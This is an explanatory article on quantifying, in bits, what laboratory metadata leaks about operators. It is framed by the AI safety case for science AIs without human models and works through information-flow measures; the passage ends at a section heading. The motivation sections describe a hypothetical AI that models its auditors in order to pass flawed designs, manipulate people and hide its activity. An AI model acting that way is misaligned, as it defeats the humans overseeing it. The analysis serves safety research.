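# How many bits about people laboratory metadata leaks

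## Why anyone would count what laboratory records say about people

Laboratory metadata is the data a laboratory stores around a scientific result: when a run started, how long each step took, the instrument settings, error flags, and whatever the user typed in. Much of it describes machines and samples, but some depends on the operator, the person who ran, handled or recorded the experiment, and is therefore a trace of that person. A start time of 22:40 narrows down the operator to people who were in the building then, and a string of aborted runs may point to someone new to the instrument.

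The reason to count what laboratory records reveal about people comes from AI safety. Some researchers in that field have proposed scientific AI systems with little knowledge of people, but a system that learns from laboratory records may also learn about the people who made them. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits and has rules for combining amounts and setting upper limits on them. Nobody appears to have directly measured how much laboratory records leak, so the available figures are converted from studies made for other purposes, such as studies of error logs, working hours and experimenters' influence on their own results.

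### The case for an AI without human models

A human model is an AI system's internal representation of how people think, choose or behave. Much safety research builds such models on purpose, because human values are hard to write down and a system can try to learn them from what people say, do and approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) called for more work on approaches that avoid human models.

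Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason concerns auditing. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The builders first run it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs look reasonable each time. But the builders can only judge whether a design looks good to them, and a bad design can look good. If the system has information about transit but none about its judges, a design they approve of is probably a good one. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it can optimize for approval itself, and the same convincing design is weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that rising scores show less and less about what the student knows.

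Kumar and Garrabrant also put the point in terms of mutual information, which is roughly how much an observer can learn about one quantity from another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, so the audit is less independent. Leaving out human models only partly solves this, because builders who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that optimises against a model of its judges while it runs.

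Another argument concerns coding errors. If the builders have a sound theory of safe AI but make a mistake in the code, Kumar and Garrabrant think they are better off when the mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences is low, because the resulting misbehaviour will depend less on what people care about. A flipped sign in an objective about puzzles should do less harm than one in an objective about human welfare. Knowledge about people also makes manipulation easier, since a system that can predict which loopholes they overlook and how they will react can more easily break into secured systems, hide its activity and mislead them.

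*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a training plan of this kind, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a model computes internally) to check that it isn't modelling anything else. The hope is to produce a restricted science AI, which would be strong at technical work but far less able to trick people than a system with a detailed picture of human behaviour.

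One difficulty Kumar and Garrabrant raised is that even tasks which seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations." A collection of puzzles, for example, reflects the people who designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant also wrote that, to the extent human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. Together, these remarks imply that the ideal amount of information about people is zero, but that zero is probably out of reach. The amount that remains therefore matters. Whether a system with only a small amount is safe is a separate question, and it is hard to debate without a number.

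### What the records contain

Laboratory records identify people even when their subject is molecules or cells. Laboratories include this information deliberately, and instruments record it by default. This is a problem for training a restricted science AI on laboratory data, which might otherwise seem well suited to the purpose.

*MARMoSET* (Kiweler, Looso and Graumann, 2019) describes the RAW file that Thermo Fisher Scientific's mass spectrometers, instruments that identify molecules by their mass and charge, write. The file opens with a header that contains the date, the original file name and information about the sample, and continues with the instrument modules, their methods, the settings and the logs. mzMatch's *Class IXRawfile*, the documentation of a program that reads these files, lists a "creator ID", the user's logon name at the time of acquisition, and an error log that records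 when in the run each error occurred. The parser code in Docs.rs' *opentfraw 1.0.5* has fields for the acquisition time from the year down to the millisecond, and a separate field for the day of the week.

These files are also large. The documentation for rawrr, a package on the software repository Bioconductor, describes a 35-minute run that produced 21,881 scans. The software returns 83 data items for one of those scans, covering ion optics, calibration and diagnostics. If every scan had as many, the file would hold about 1.8 million such values. Nearly all of them presumably depend on the machine and the sample. But the file's original name begins with the date of the run, so deleting only the date field would not remove the date.

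Files from other instruments can hold more. A flow cytometer measures cells one at a time as they pass a detector, and *Data File Standard for Flow Cytometry* (Spidlen, Moore and colleagues, 2021) defines the file format that such machines share. Its optional fields include the operator's name, the investigator who initiated the experiment, the last person to modify the data, and the clock times when acquisition began and ended, to a hundredth of a second. Another optional field holds free comments, such as the standard's example of a note that incubation lasted 47 minutes, a detail that would otherwise go in a paper notebook. A file with only the required fields, which describe how to read the measurements, still conforms to the standard.

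Researchers add more information about people when they organise a study. In *A high-throughput behavioral screening platform for measuring chemotaxis by C. elegans*, Fryer, Guha and colleagues (2024) tested whether 90 plant compounds attract or repel a small roundworm. Liquid-handling machines dispensed the worms and flatbed scanners photographed them, but the metadata sheet still has a column for the experimenter, next to the assay date, plate, compound, worm strain, humidity and temperature. The team used this metadata to look for variation between trials. This is useful because an analyst who cannot see who did what on which day may mistake a difference between days for an effect of a compound.

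Electronic notebooks record the most about people. *Implementation and use of cloud-based electronic lab notebook* (Riley, Hattaway and Felse, 2017) describes a bioprocess engineering course at Northwestern University in which teams of three or four students kept their records in a program called LabArchives. Every student had an account, and the instructors could track each entry by username and time stamp. Revisions appeared under the identity of the team's notebook leader, so the instructors required whoever made a change to give their name and a reason in the comments, and treated anonymous revisions as invalid. The course was training students in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) standard under which data should be legible, original and accurate, and should also be attributable and recorded at the time of the work, which means keeping track of who and when.

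For some laboratories this is also a legal requirement. The FDA's rule on electronic records, as given in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires audit trails that record the date and time of operator entries and of actions that create, modify or delete a record. Later changes must not obscure earlier information, and laboratories must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The rule covers the laboratory's own records and does not require anyone to give the audit trail to an AI developer.

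*The Open Reaction Database* presents a public repository for data on organic chemical reactions. Its abstract mentions training machine-learning models among the uses that badly structured data has held back. According to Open Reaction Database's *The Schema*, each reaction can include provenance, meaning who performed the experiment and where, and who prepared the entry. Automated checks on submissions require every provenance entry to include a creation time, and reject any creation time earlier than the start of the experiment. A developer who trained a model on the complete entries would also train it on names, places and times.

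### Bits, priors and entropy

File size is a poor guide to how much a record leaks about people. A time of day recorded to the hundredth of a second can take 8.64 million values, so storing it takes about 23 bits. Most of those bits reveal nothing about who pressed the button. Measuring the leakage requires specifying a secret, which is the fact about people that might leak, and an observer who is trying to learn it.

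Suppose a laboratory has 20 operators and the secret S is which of them ran a given experiment. This is a much narrower fact than "human preferences", but it is easy to define and count. The prior is the probability the observer gives each value of S before seeing the record. If the observer has no reason to favour anyone, each operator has a prior probability of 1/20.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. It cuts a field of equally likely candidates in half. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits:

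H(S) = Σ p(s) · log₂(1/p(s))

The sum runs over all possible values s, and p(s) is the prior probability of each. With 20 equally likely operators, every term is the same and the entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. This is close to the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the operator. Four questions can distinguish 16 people and five can distinguish 32, and the best strategy for 20 people takes 4.4 questions on average.

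The number of bits depends on the prior. If one operator runs half of all experiments and the other 19 share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 3.12 bits. The observer has less to learn because they can guess the busy operator and be right half the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the real records above. A team of two did Fryer and colleagues' experiments. If they shared the work equally and the experimenter column distinguishes them, the column provides log₂ 2 = 1 bit about who did each experiment. In Riley and colleagues' course, a revision under the notebook leader's identity leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about who made it in a team of four equally active students, and the compulsory comment removes that uncertainty.

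### Channels and mutual information

A logon name settles the matter at once and reveals all 4.32 bits. Most traces are weaker. Suppose 12 of the 20 operators belong to a day team and eight to an evening team, and the record R shows only whether the run started during the day or in the evening. People sometimes swap, so each operator does 90 percent of their runs on their own shift. A channel is a table that gives the probability of each observable record for each value of the secret, and in this case it is short:

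| Who ran the experiment | Record shows "day" | Record shows "evening" |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 day-team operators | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Each of the 8 evening-team operators | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A "day" record turns up 58 percent of the time. An observer who sees one should raise the probability of each day-team operator from 5 to 7.8 percent and lower that of each evening-team operator to 0.9 percent. The remaining uncertainty is then 3.91 bits. After an "evening" record it is 3.68 bits. Weighted by how often each record occurs, the average is 3.81 bits, which is the conditional entropy H(S|R). Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret from seeing the record:

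I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R) = 4.32 − 3.81 = 0.51 bits

Summing p(s) · p(r|s) · log₂[p(r|s)/p(r)] over all operators and records gives the same number, where p(r|s) is the table entry and p(r) is how often the record occurs overall. The result would be 0.97 bits if nobody ever swapped shifts, and zero if both teams worked the same hours, because the two rows of the table would then match.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either the secret or the record. The 23-digit clock time can therefore reveal at most 4.32 bits about which of the 20 operators was at work, and a yes/no error flag can reveal at most one bit. Both limits apply to averages, so a rare record may identify someone outright even when the average is small. This is one reason researchers also use other measures of leakage.

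### What later processing cannot add

An AI developer rarely feeds in records as they come. A program may round the times, drop some columns and merge files before training starts, and the training then turns the data into the numerical weights of a model. The data-processing inequality covers all of these steps at once. Let T be anything computed from the record R, with or without added randomness, by a process that has no other access to the secret S. Then

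I(S;T) ≤ I(S;R)

Someone who already has R learns nothing more about S from T, so R and T together reveal exactly I(S;R) about S. Together they must reveal at least as much as T does alone, which is I(S;T), so I(S;T) ≤ I(S;R).

This is a strong result for a restricted science AI. If the records reveal at most 0.51 bits about who ran an experiment, no model that learns about that experiment only from those records can reveal more, whatever its size or training method. The STEM AI plan depends on transparency tools to find out what a model has learned, whereas a limit on the data holds even if nobody can interpret the model.

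The condition about other access to the secret is easy to break. Suppose nobody swaps shifts, but a manager picks the two teams at random every week. The start time alone then reveals nothing about who ran an experiment, because everyone is equally likely to be on either shift. If everyone does the same amount of work, the staff roster alone reveals nothing either. An observer with both learns 0.97 bits about who ran it. A developer who checked the two files separately would find no leakage, so the R in the inequality has to include everything the system receives.

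The shift example specified its channel, but real laboratories do not supply one, so the first question is how much a single record leaks, about which secret, and how anyone could estimate that from actual files. The second is how the total leakage grows across records, since an AI system would train on thousands of experiments. If one person ran a thousand of them, the total about that person's identity could not be a thousand times 0.51 bits, because there are only 4.32 bits to learn, but a different secret may contain far more. The third question is what upper limit on the total a designer could prove before training begins.

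## Which facts about people are being measured

The number of bits a record reveals about people is undefined until someone chooses a fact about them, lists its possible values and gives each one a probability. For example, a logon name reveals all 4.32 bits about which of 20 operators ran an experiment, but zero bits about whether the operator was tired if everyone in the laboratory is tired equally often. *Thoughts on Human Models* uses the phrase "human preferences", but nobody has such a list for those, so any calculation has to start from something narrower.

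### Four kinds of secret

Most of what laboratory metadata could plausibly reveal about people falls under one of these secrets:

| Secret | Example of an exact question | Most that records can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which of n operators ran this experiment? | log₂ n bits, or 4.32 bits for 20 operators |
| Lasting trait | What is this operator's long-run average time for a pipetting step? | No fixed maximum |
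| Passing state | Was the operator tired during this run? | 1 bit per run, or log₂ k bits for a scale with k levels |
| General regularity | Do people slow down late in a shift? | 1 bit for yes or no, but no fixed maximum for how much they slow down |

There is no fixed maximum to the number of bits needed to describe a trait like speed, because it can take any value on a continuous scale. Suppose an operator's average time is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 80 seconds. Placing it in one of four ten-second bands takes 2 bits, placing it in one of 40 one-second bands takes 5.32 bits, and each further decimal place adds 3.32 bits. The same applies to skill and habitual bias, such as a tendency to round readings upwards.

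In practice, noise limits what a record reveals about a trait. If operators' averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and each operator's times vary around their own average by the same amount, a single duration reveals half a bit about that average, however many decimals the clock records. There is also a maximum if the observer has a file of everyone's average speed. The operator's identity then determines the trait, so the observer can learn at most 4.32 bits about it. Adding separate figures for identity and traits may therefore count the same information twice.

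A temporary state may have less entropy than its maximum. If operators are tired in one run out of ten, whether an operator was tired in a given run has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Because the state can change with every run, new records keep adding information, and the total grows differently from the total about one person's identity.

A general regularity is a fact about the process that produces all the records, so every record can be evidence for it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI models, separating the information a model holds about a specific dataset from the information it holds about the process that generated the data. In its experiments, models trained on text memorised particulars until they reached their capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model). When the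 data exceeded that capacity, general patterns began to replace the particulars.

A model trained on a great many laboratory records might likewise retain the regularities but not who ran each experiment. However, limited capacity gives identities little protection. Recording the operator takes 4.32 bits per experiment, so a million experiments would take about 1.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

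### Badge numbers and pooled timings

Suppose a laboratory gives each of its 20 operators a random badge number and draws lots to decide who runs each experiment. Its log records only each experiment's number and the operator's badge number. An observer with the staff list learns the full 4.32 bits about who ran each experiment. After a million experiments this comes to 4.3 million bits, but the observer still can't tell whether any operator is quick or careless, or whether people slow down late in a shift. If operators chose their own experiments instead, the order of the badge numbers could also reveal behaviour, such as who works in long unbroken stretches.

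Suppose 10,000 operators at many laboratories contribute timings to a shared log. Someone removes every name, date and site and shuffles the lines, so that each line gives only the hours since the shift began and the duration of one step. If everyone contributes equally and the observer knows nothing about them individually, all 10,000 are equally likely to have produced any given line, so the log reveals zero bits about identity. But it can still show whether people slow down late in a shift and by how much. Eight hourly averages, each on a scale of 32 levels, take at most 40 bits. Those bits are part of a human model, unlike the 4.3 million bits in the badge log.

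A real project resembles the pooled log. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The extra training lowered the average negative log-likelihood of these unseen people's responses by 0.14, or about 0.2 bits per response if the logarithms are natural. This measure falls as a model gives higher probabilities to what people actually do. The resulting model, Centaur, also helped predict how long people took to respond, although the extra training covered only their responses. A statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 58 percent of the variation in response times, compared with 40 percent using the original Llama's.

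Laboratory metadata is much less useful than the Centaur data for modelling how people behave. The Centaur data comes from psychology experiments designed to expose how people choose, and it keeps each participant's session in order, which the shuffled log does not. Centaur does show that a model trained on some people's behaviour can predict other people's.

### Why regularities matter most for human models

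The worry about human models, including Kumar and Garrabrant's point about manipulation, is mainly about regularities in how people behave. Knowing that people check less carefully at the end of the day might help a system get a bad design past its auditors. Knowing who ran experiment 4,017 would not help if the auditors never worked in the laboratory that supplied the data. An operator's traits matter if that operator later audits the system, but the fact that someone was tired during one run has little use on its own.

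Privacy research has nearly the opposite priorities. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) defends the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, a method that adds noise to protect individual respondents. It gives the example of Mr S, who smokes. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can infer that his risk is raised, but Bun and colleagues argue that the studies did not violate his privacy. Critics of differential privacy had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and locations, and found the predictions about as accurate with the newly protected data as with the earlier census data. Bun and colleagues counted this as a success, since the method is meant to preserve patterns in the population.

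*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) raises a problem for this division. In its experiments, a classifier predicted private facts about people who had contributed no data almost as well as about people who had. Whether or not such prediction violates anyone's privacy, it is close to what a restricted science AI should be unable to do. A developer who removes names, or uses a method that protects only individuals, may leave the most relevant information in place.

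One objection is that predicting people's behaviour does not amount to understanding them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argued that Centaur's predictions are no evidence that it works like a human mind, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. On one decision task, they got comparable results from other language models given only information about the task's structure. This is a good argument against treating Centaur as a theory of cognition, but it does little to reduce the worry about manipulation, because accurate predictions are enough to manipulate people. It is more relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's separate concern that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

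Identity can still matter indirectly. If the pooled log included badge numbers, an observer could separate differences between people from ordinary variation in one person's work, and so learn how much people differ. A name also links the record to any other information the system has received about that person.

Garrabrant has distinguished the amount of information from the danger it poses. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between him and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, about systems that people train by commenting on their reasoning as well as their answers. Shah guessed that such comments might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add only about 1 percent in a system for sales or marketing. Garrabrant agreed that the sales system's mutual information would hardly change,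 but thought the comments would still bring it somewhat closer to manipulation.

### Leakage when the result is released anyway

A restricted science AI has to receive scientific results because its purpose is to learn from them. The results alone may reveal something about the operator, for instance if one person's yields are always slightly low. A designer cannot prevent that without withholding the results, but can decide whether to include the metadata. The useful quantity for this decision is how much the metadata reveals about people beyond what the results already reveal.

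Let S be the secret, Y the scientific result and M the metadata. Conditional mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret from seeing the metadata, for an observer who already has the result:

I(S;M|Y) = H(S|Y) − H(S|M,Y)

Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2007), in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*, give this definition in their work on programs that leak confidential data. The total leakage is then a sum:

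I(S;M,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S;M|Y)

Only the second term depends on the decision about metadata.

Conditional mutual information can be much smaller than ordinary mutual information. Suppose the results file labels every sample with the operator's initials, and no two operators share initials. A metadata column of operator names reveals 4.32 bits by itself but adds zero bits to what the results already reveal, so deleting it would not reduce the leak.

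It can also be larger, for the same reason that the start time and the staff roster revealed something about the operator only in combination. Suppose operators A and B each run half of the experiments, and the protocol sets the stirring speed by a coin toss. Because the two have different habits in adding a reagent, their yields respond to the speed in opposite ways:

| | Fast stirring | Slow stirring |
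|---|---|---|
| Operator A | High yield | Low yield |
| Operator B | Low yield | High yield |

An observer can learn nothing about the operator from the stirring speed alone, because a coin chose it, or from the yield alone, because both operators get high yields half the time. But an observer who knows the operators' habits and sees fast stirring with a high yield can be certain that A ran the experiment. I(S;M) and I(S;Y) are both zero, while I(S;M|Y) is 1 bit. If the pattern held only 90 percent of the time, the conditional value would be 0.53 bits.

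The figure is an average over results, and a few results may account for most of it. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) uses conditional mutual information to measure leaks in software, and gives the example of a program that takes one public and one secret number. When the public number is divisible by four, the program outputs the remainder after dividing the secret number by four, which reveals 2 bits. Otherwise, the output reveals nothing about the secret. The average leakage is 0.5 bits, although no single run leaks that amount.

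### What the observer already knows

An observer can learn only what it does not already know. Suppose the pooled log settles whether people slow down late in a shift. A system that assigned each answer a probability of 50 percent would gain 1 bit. A system trained on a large amount of human writing may already assign a probability of 95 percent to people slowing down. The entropy is then 0.29 bits, so the system would gain at most 0.29 bits on average from the same log.

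Centaur's results are consistent with this. Before the extra training on psychology data, Llama already scored 0.58 on predicting people's responses (lower is better), close to the 0.56 of models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The extra training improved the score to 0.44. A system that hadn't been trained on text as Llama had would presumably have had more to learn from the same data. A text-trained system may learn little because it already has a model of people, so low leakage to it is not evidence of safety.

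Background knowledge can instead increase what an observer learns about identity. The badge log gives an observer no information about which named person ran an experiment until they have the staff list, which lets them identify the person exactly. In an example from Clark and colleagues, someone has one attempt at guessing a colleague's password. The attempt leaks 0.54 bits on average if the guesser knows that the password is one of eight colour words, but only 0.006 bits if they know just how people generally choose passwords.

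Language models have a lot of background knowledge that could help in this way. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent with internet access that could identify users of the forum Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. Those texts reveal far more about their writers than a typical instrument log does, but the free comments in a laboratory notebook may be closer to them in how much they reveal.

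An observer's prior may also be wrong. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider) describes an attacker who is 98 percent sure that a password is A and gives B and C 1 percent each, when the password is actually C. A failed attempt with A leaves B and C equally likely, so the attacker's uncertainty rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, even though the attacker has learned something true. Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure how much closer the belief moves to the truth, which here is 5.64 bits. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) explains that the problem comes from using the same probabilities to describe what the observer believes and to judge how well the observer does. The problem disappears when averaged over all possible records, provided the prior matches how often each value of the secret occurs.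 A system whose prior is wrong about how people behave does not meet that condition, and could gain more information from a record than its mutual information suggests.

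## Measuring the leakage of a single record

Suppose operators A, B, C and D each run a quarter of a laboratory's experiments, and the instrument stores a single piece of metadata about each run, an error flag. A, B and C make an error in 1 percent of their runs, and D in 4 percent. The secret S is who ran the experiment and the record R is the flag, so the channel is:

| Who ran the experiment | Flag | No flag |
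|---|---|---|
| A, B or C (each) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The flag appears in 1.75 percent of records. Seeing it raises the probability of D from 25 to 57 percent and lowers the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.66. Seeing no flag lowers the probability of D to 24.4 percent and raises each of the others to 25.2 percent, so the uncertainty stays almost the same. Averaged over all records, the mutual information is 0.006 bits.

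The leak seems negligible by mutual information, but researchers use several other measures in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that studies how much programs reveal. The same flag can leak nothing or more than a bit, depending on what the observer wants.

### Smith's two programs

In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith argued that mutual information can rank leaks in the wrong order. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce his calculation. In its smallest version, the secret is a 16-bit number, with all 65,536 values equally likely. One program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. The other program always prints the secret's last three bits.

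An observer with one guess will be right at least one time in eight after running the program that sometimes prints everything, but only one time in 8,192 after running the one that always prints three bits. Measured by mutual information, the first program is nevertheless the safer of the two, because it leaks 2.17 bits and the second leaks 3.

Mutual information is an average, and the program that prints everything in one run out of eight reveals almost nothing in the other seven. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, points out that this average suits Shannon's original problem, a communication line used many times. It is less suitable for an observer who sees only one or a few outputs.

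Metadata that leaks fewer bits can still make an operator easier to identify. Suppose a laboratory has 20 equally busy operators, and a log prints the operator's name in one record out of eight, at random, and leaves the field blank in the rest. The mutual information between the name field and the operator's identity is an eighth of 4.32 bits, or 0.54 bits. The start times of the day and evening teams leak more by this measure, 0.97 bits if nobody swaps shifts. But an observer with one guess identifies the operator 16.9 percent of the time with the log and 10 percent of the time with the start times.

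The discrepancy grows with the number of operators. With 4,096 operators, the log would reveal 1.5 bits, and a code showing which of four equally large sites the operator worked at would reveal 2 bits. But the observer would have a 12.5 percent chance of naming the operator with the log and a 0.1 percent chance with the site code.

Fano's inequality uses mutual information to limit how often an observer can guess a secret correctly, but the limit is often weak. Smith gives the example of a program that prints the last five bits of a 32-bit secret. Fano's inequality guarantees that the observer guesses wrong at least 81 percent of the time, but the actual figure is more than 99.999999 percent. For the error flag, it guarantees at least 63 percent, and the actual figure is 74 percent.

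### Min-entropy leakage

Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. Before seeing the record, an observer with one guess should name the most probable value of the secret, and will be right with probability

V(S) = max p(s)

After seeing the record, the observer should name whichever value is then most probable. The average chance of being right is

V(S|R) = Σ max p(s) · p(r|s)

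where the sum runs over the possible records r, and the maximum is over the values s. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the record raises this chance:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ [V(S|R) / V(S)]

For the error flag, V(S) is 0.25. The observer's best guess is D when there is a flag, which adds 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 to the chance of a correct guess, and any one of A, B or C when there is no flag, which adds 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.2475. The total is 0.2575, or 1.03 times the original chance, so the leakage is log₂ 1.03, or 0.043 bits. The observer gets three more names right in every 400 records.

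This measure ranks Smith's programs in the expected order. The general formulas in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) give a leakage of about 13 bits of the 16-bit secret for the program that sometimes prints everything, and 3 bits for the other. In the laboratory with 20 operators, the log leaks 1.75 bits and the start times leak 1 bit.

Min-entropy leakage can also miss information when one value of the secret is much more likely than the others. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a cancer test that detects 90 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7 percent of healthy people. If one person in 125 has cancer, a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8 to 9.4 percent. The best single guess is still "no cancer", so the min-entropy leakage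 is zero.

If the error flag behaves as before but A runs 27 of every 30 experiments and B, C and D run one each, a flag raises the probability that D ran the experiment from 3.3 to 12.1 percent. A remains the best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, but the leak still shows up in the mutual information, which is 0.0012 bits.

### Channel capacity and the gaps between the figures

A designer may not know how the operators will share the work, or what the observer believes about it. One response is to use the prior that makes the leak largest. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that the channel can give under any prior:

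C = max I(S;R)

where the maximum is over all priors p(s). It limits how much one record can reveal on average, whoever runs the experiments.

A, B and C have identical rows in the table, so only D's share of the work matters. Call it q, and let h(x) be the entropy of a yes/no question whose answer is yes with probability x. Then

I(S;R) = h(0.01 + 0.03q) − (1 − q) · h(0.01) − q · h(0.04)

This is largest, at 0.0072 bits, when q is about 0.45. The difference between 0.0060 and 0.0072 bits therefore comes only from the prior. With equal shares, D runs a quarter of the experiments, and the flag would reveal slightly more if D ran nearly half.

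The gap between 0.0072 and 0.043 bits has a different cause. Flagged records contribute 2.25 percentage points of the 3 percent improvement in guessing, and unflagged records, where A, B and C are slightly more likely than D, contribute the other 0.75. But unflagged records supply only about 2 percent of the mutual information. This is because guessing depends only on which probability is highest, while uncertainty depends on all four, and in unflagged records the small rise in three of them almost cancels the effect of the fall in the fourth.

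When operators differ slightly, the improvement in guessing is roughly proportional to the difference, while mutual information is roughly proportional to its square. The ratio of the first measure to the second therefore has no upper limit. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows this with a simple two-way channel. If two equally busy operators triggered the flag in 49 and 51 percent of their runs, the mutual information would be 0.0003 bits and the min-entropy leakage 0.029 bits, a hundred times as much. The gap disappears when the record identifies the operator exactly. For example, a column of names for four equally busy operators leaks 2 bits by every measure described so far.

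### Observers who want something other than the name

Some observers have several guesses, want only part of the secret, or lose something if they are wrong. A gain function g(w,s) covers these cases by stating how much the guess w is worth when the secret is s. The observer's best expected gain without the record is

V_g(S) = max Σ p(s) · g(w,s)

where the maximum is over guesses and the sum is over values of the secret. With the record it is

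V_g(S|R) = Σ max Σ p(s) · p(r|s) · g(w,s)

where the outer sum is over records, and the observer can choose a different guess for each. The leakage is log₂ [V_g(S|R) / V_g(S)]. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0, this is min-entropy leakage.

*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) shows how much the measured leakage depends on what the observer wants. In its example, a database holds 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program reveals the password of one user at random. The program leaks 10 bits out of 10,000 to someone who wants the whole database, about 1 bit out of 10 to someone who wants a particular user's password, and 10 bits out of 10 to someone who would accept any user's password. A system looking for a single weak point among many people would resemble the last observer.

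The error flag also leaks different amounts to different observers:

- Someone with two guesses at the name goes from a 50 to a 50.75 percent chance of success, a leakage of 0.021 bits.
- Someone looking for the error-prone operator may value correctly identifying D three times as much as correctly ruling D out. The leakage is then 0.043 bits.
- Someone cautious may be able to decline to guess, and value that at 0.6 of a correct guess. Even a flag makes D only 57 percent likely, so this observer always declines and the leakage is zero.

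All these figures are logarithms of ratios, so they don't show the absolute size of a gain. Alvim and colleagues point out that the password program leaks 10 bits both to a person who wants the whole database and to a person who wants any password. The first person's chance of success rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to a still negligible 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, while the second's rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference between the gains before and after the leak, which is more useful when gains stand for money or harm.

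### Maximal leakage

It is hard to write down a gain function for a future AI system, because that means knowing what the system will want. Maximal leakage avoids the problem by allowing for every possible aim. Let U be any fact that depends on the secret, perhaps with some added chance, and that affects the record only through the secret. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the record can raise the chance of guessing any such U. Issa and colleagues proved that this search over endless possible facts has a simple answer:

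L(S→R) = log₂ Σ max p(r|s)

The sum is over records, and the maximum is over all values of the secret with a non-zero prior. To compute the sum from the table, the designer adds up the largest entry in each column. For the error flag, this gives 0.04 + 0.99 = 1.03, so the maximal leakage is 0.043 bits.

The proof that nothing can exceed this limit starts with the chance that a guess u is right and the record is r, which is the sum over operators s of p(s) · p(u|s) · p(r|s). Replacing every p(r|s) with the largest entry in the column for r cannot lower the sum, which then equals that entry times the probability of u. That probability is at most the observer's original chance of guessing U. Summing over all records therefore gives a new chance of at most the original chance times the sum of the column maxima.

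Maximal leakage depends on the prior only through which operators are possible. When A runs 27 of every 30 experiments, min-entropy leakage is zero but maximal leakage is still 0.043 bits. The larger figure can be right when an observer is guessing the batch of samples rather than the operator. Suppose the laboratory has 30 equally used batches, and A handles 27 of them while B, C and D handle one each. The observer starts with a 1 in 30 chance of guessing the batch. The best guess is D's batch after a flag and one of A's after no flag. This raises the overall chance of success to 1.03 in 30, exactly the 3 percent improvement that maximal leakage allows.

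Issa and colleagues also showed that maximal leakage stays the same if the observer chooses what to guess after seeing the record, makes several guesses, or is scored with any non-negative gain function. Maximal leakage is never less than mutual information, so a limit on it also limits mutual information. A record with a maximal leakage of L bits cannot raise the chance that any guess is correct by more than 1 − 2⁻ᴸ, which is 2.9 percentage points for the error flag.

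Conditional maximal leakage applies when the observer already has other information, such as the scientific result. It takes the worst case over what that information might be, while conditional mutual information takes the average. In the example where stirring speed and yield together pointed to the operator 90 percent of the time, the speed adds 0.53 bits by conditional mutual information and 0.85 bits by conditional maximal leakage.

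Allowing for every possible aim can make the measure too pessimistic. In the earlier example of operators whose average times follow a bell curve, a single duration reveals half a bit about the operator's average by mutual information, but its maximal leakage is infinite. A bell curve puts no upper limit on how slow an operator can be, so every duration is typical of some possible operator, and the sum of the maxima is infinite. If the designer can guarantee that all averages lie between 40 and 80 seconds, and individual times vary with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the maximal leakage falls to 1.38 bits.

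### Facts that are only correlated with the secret

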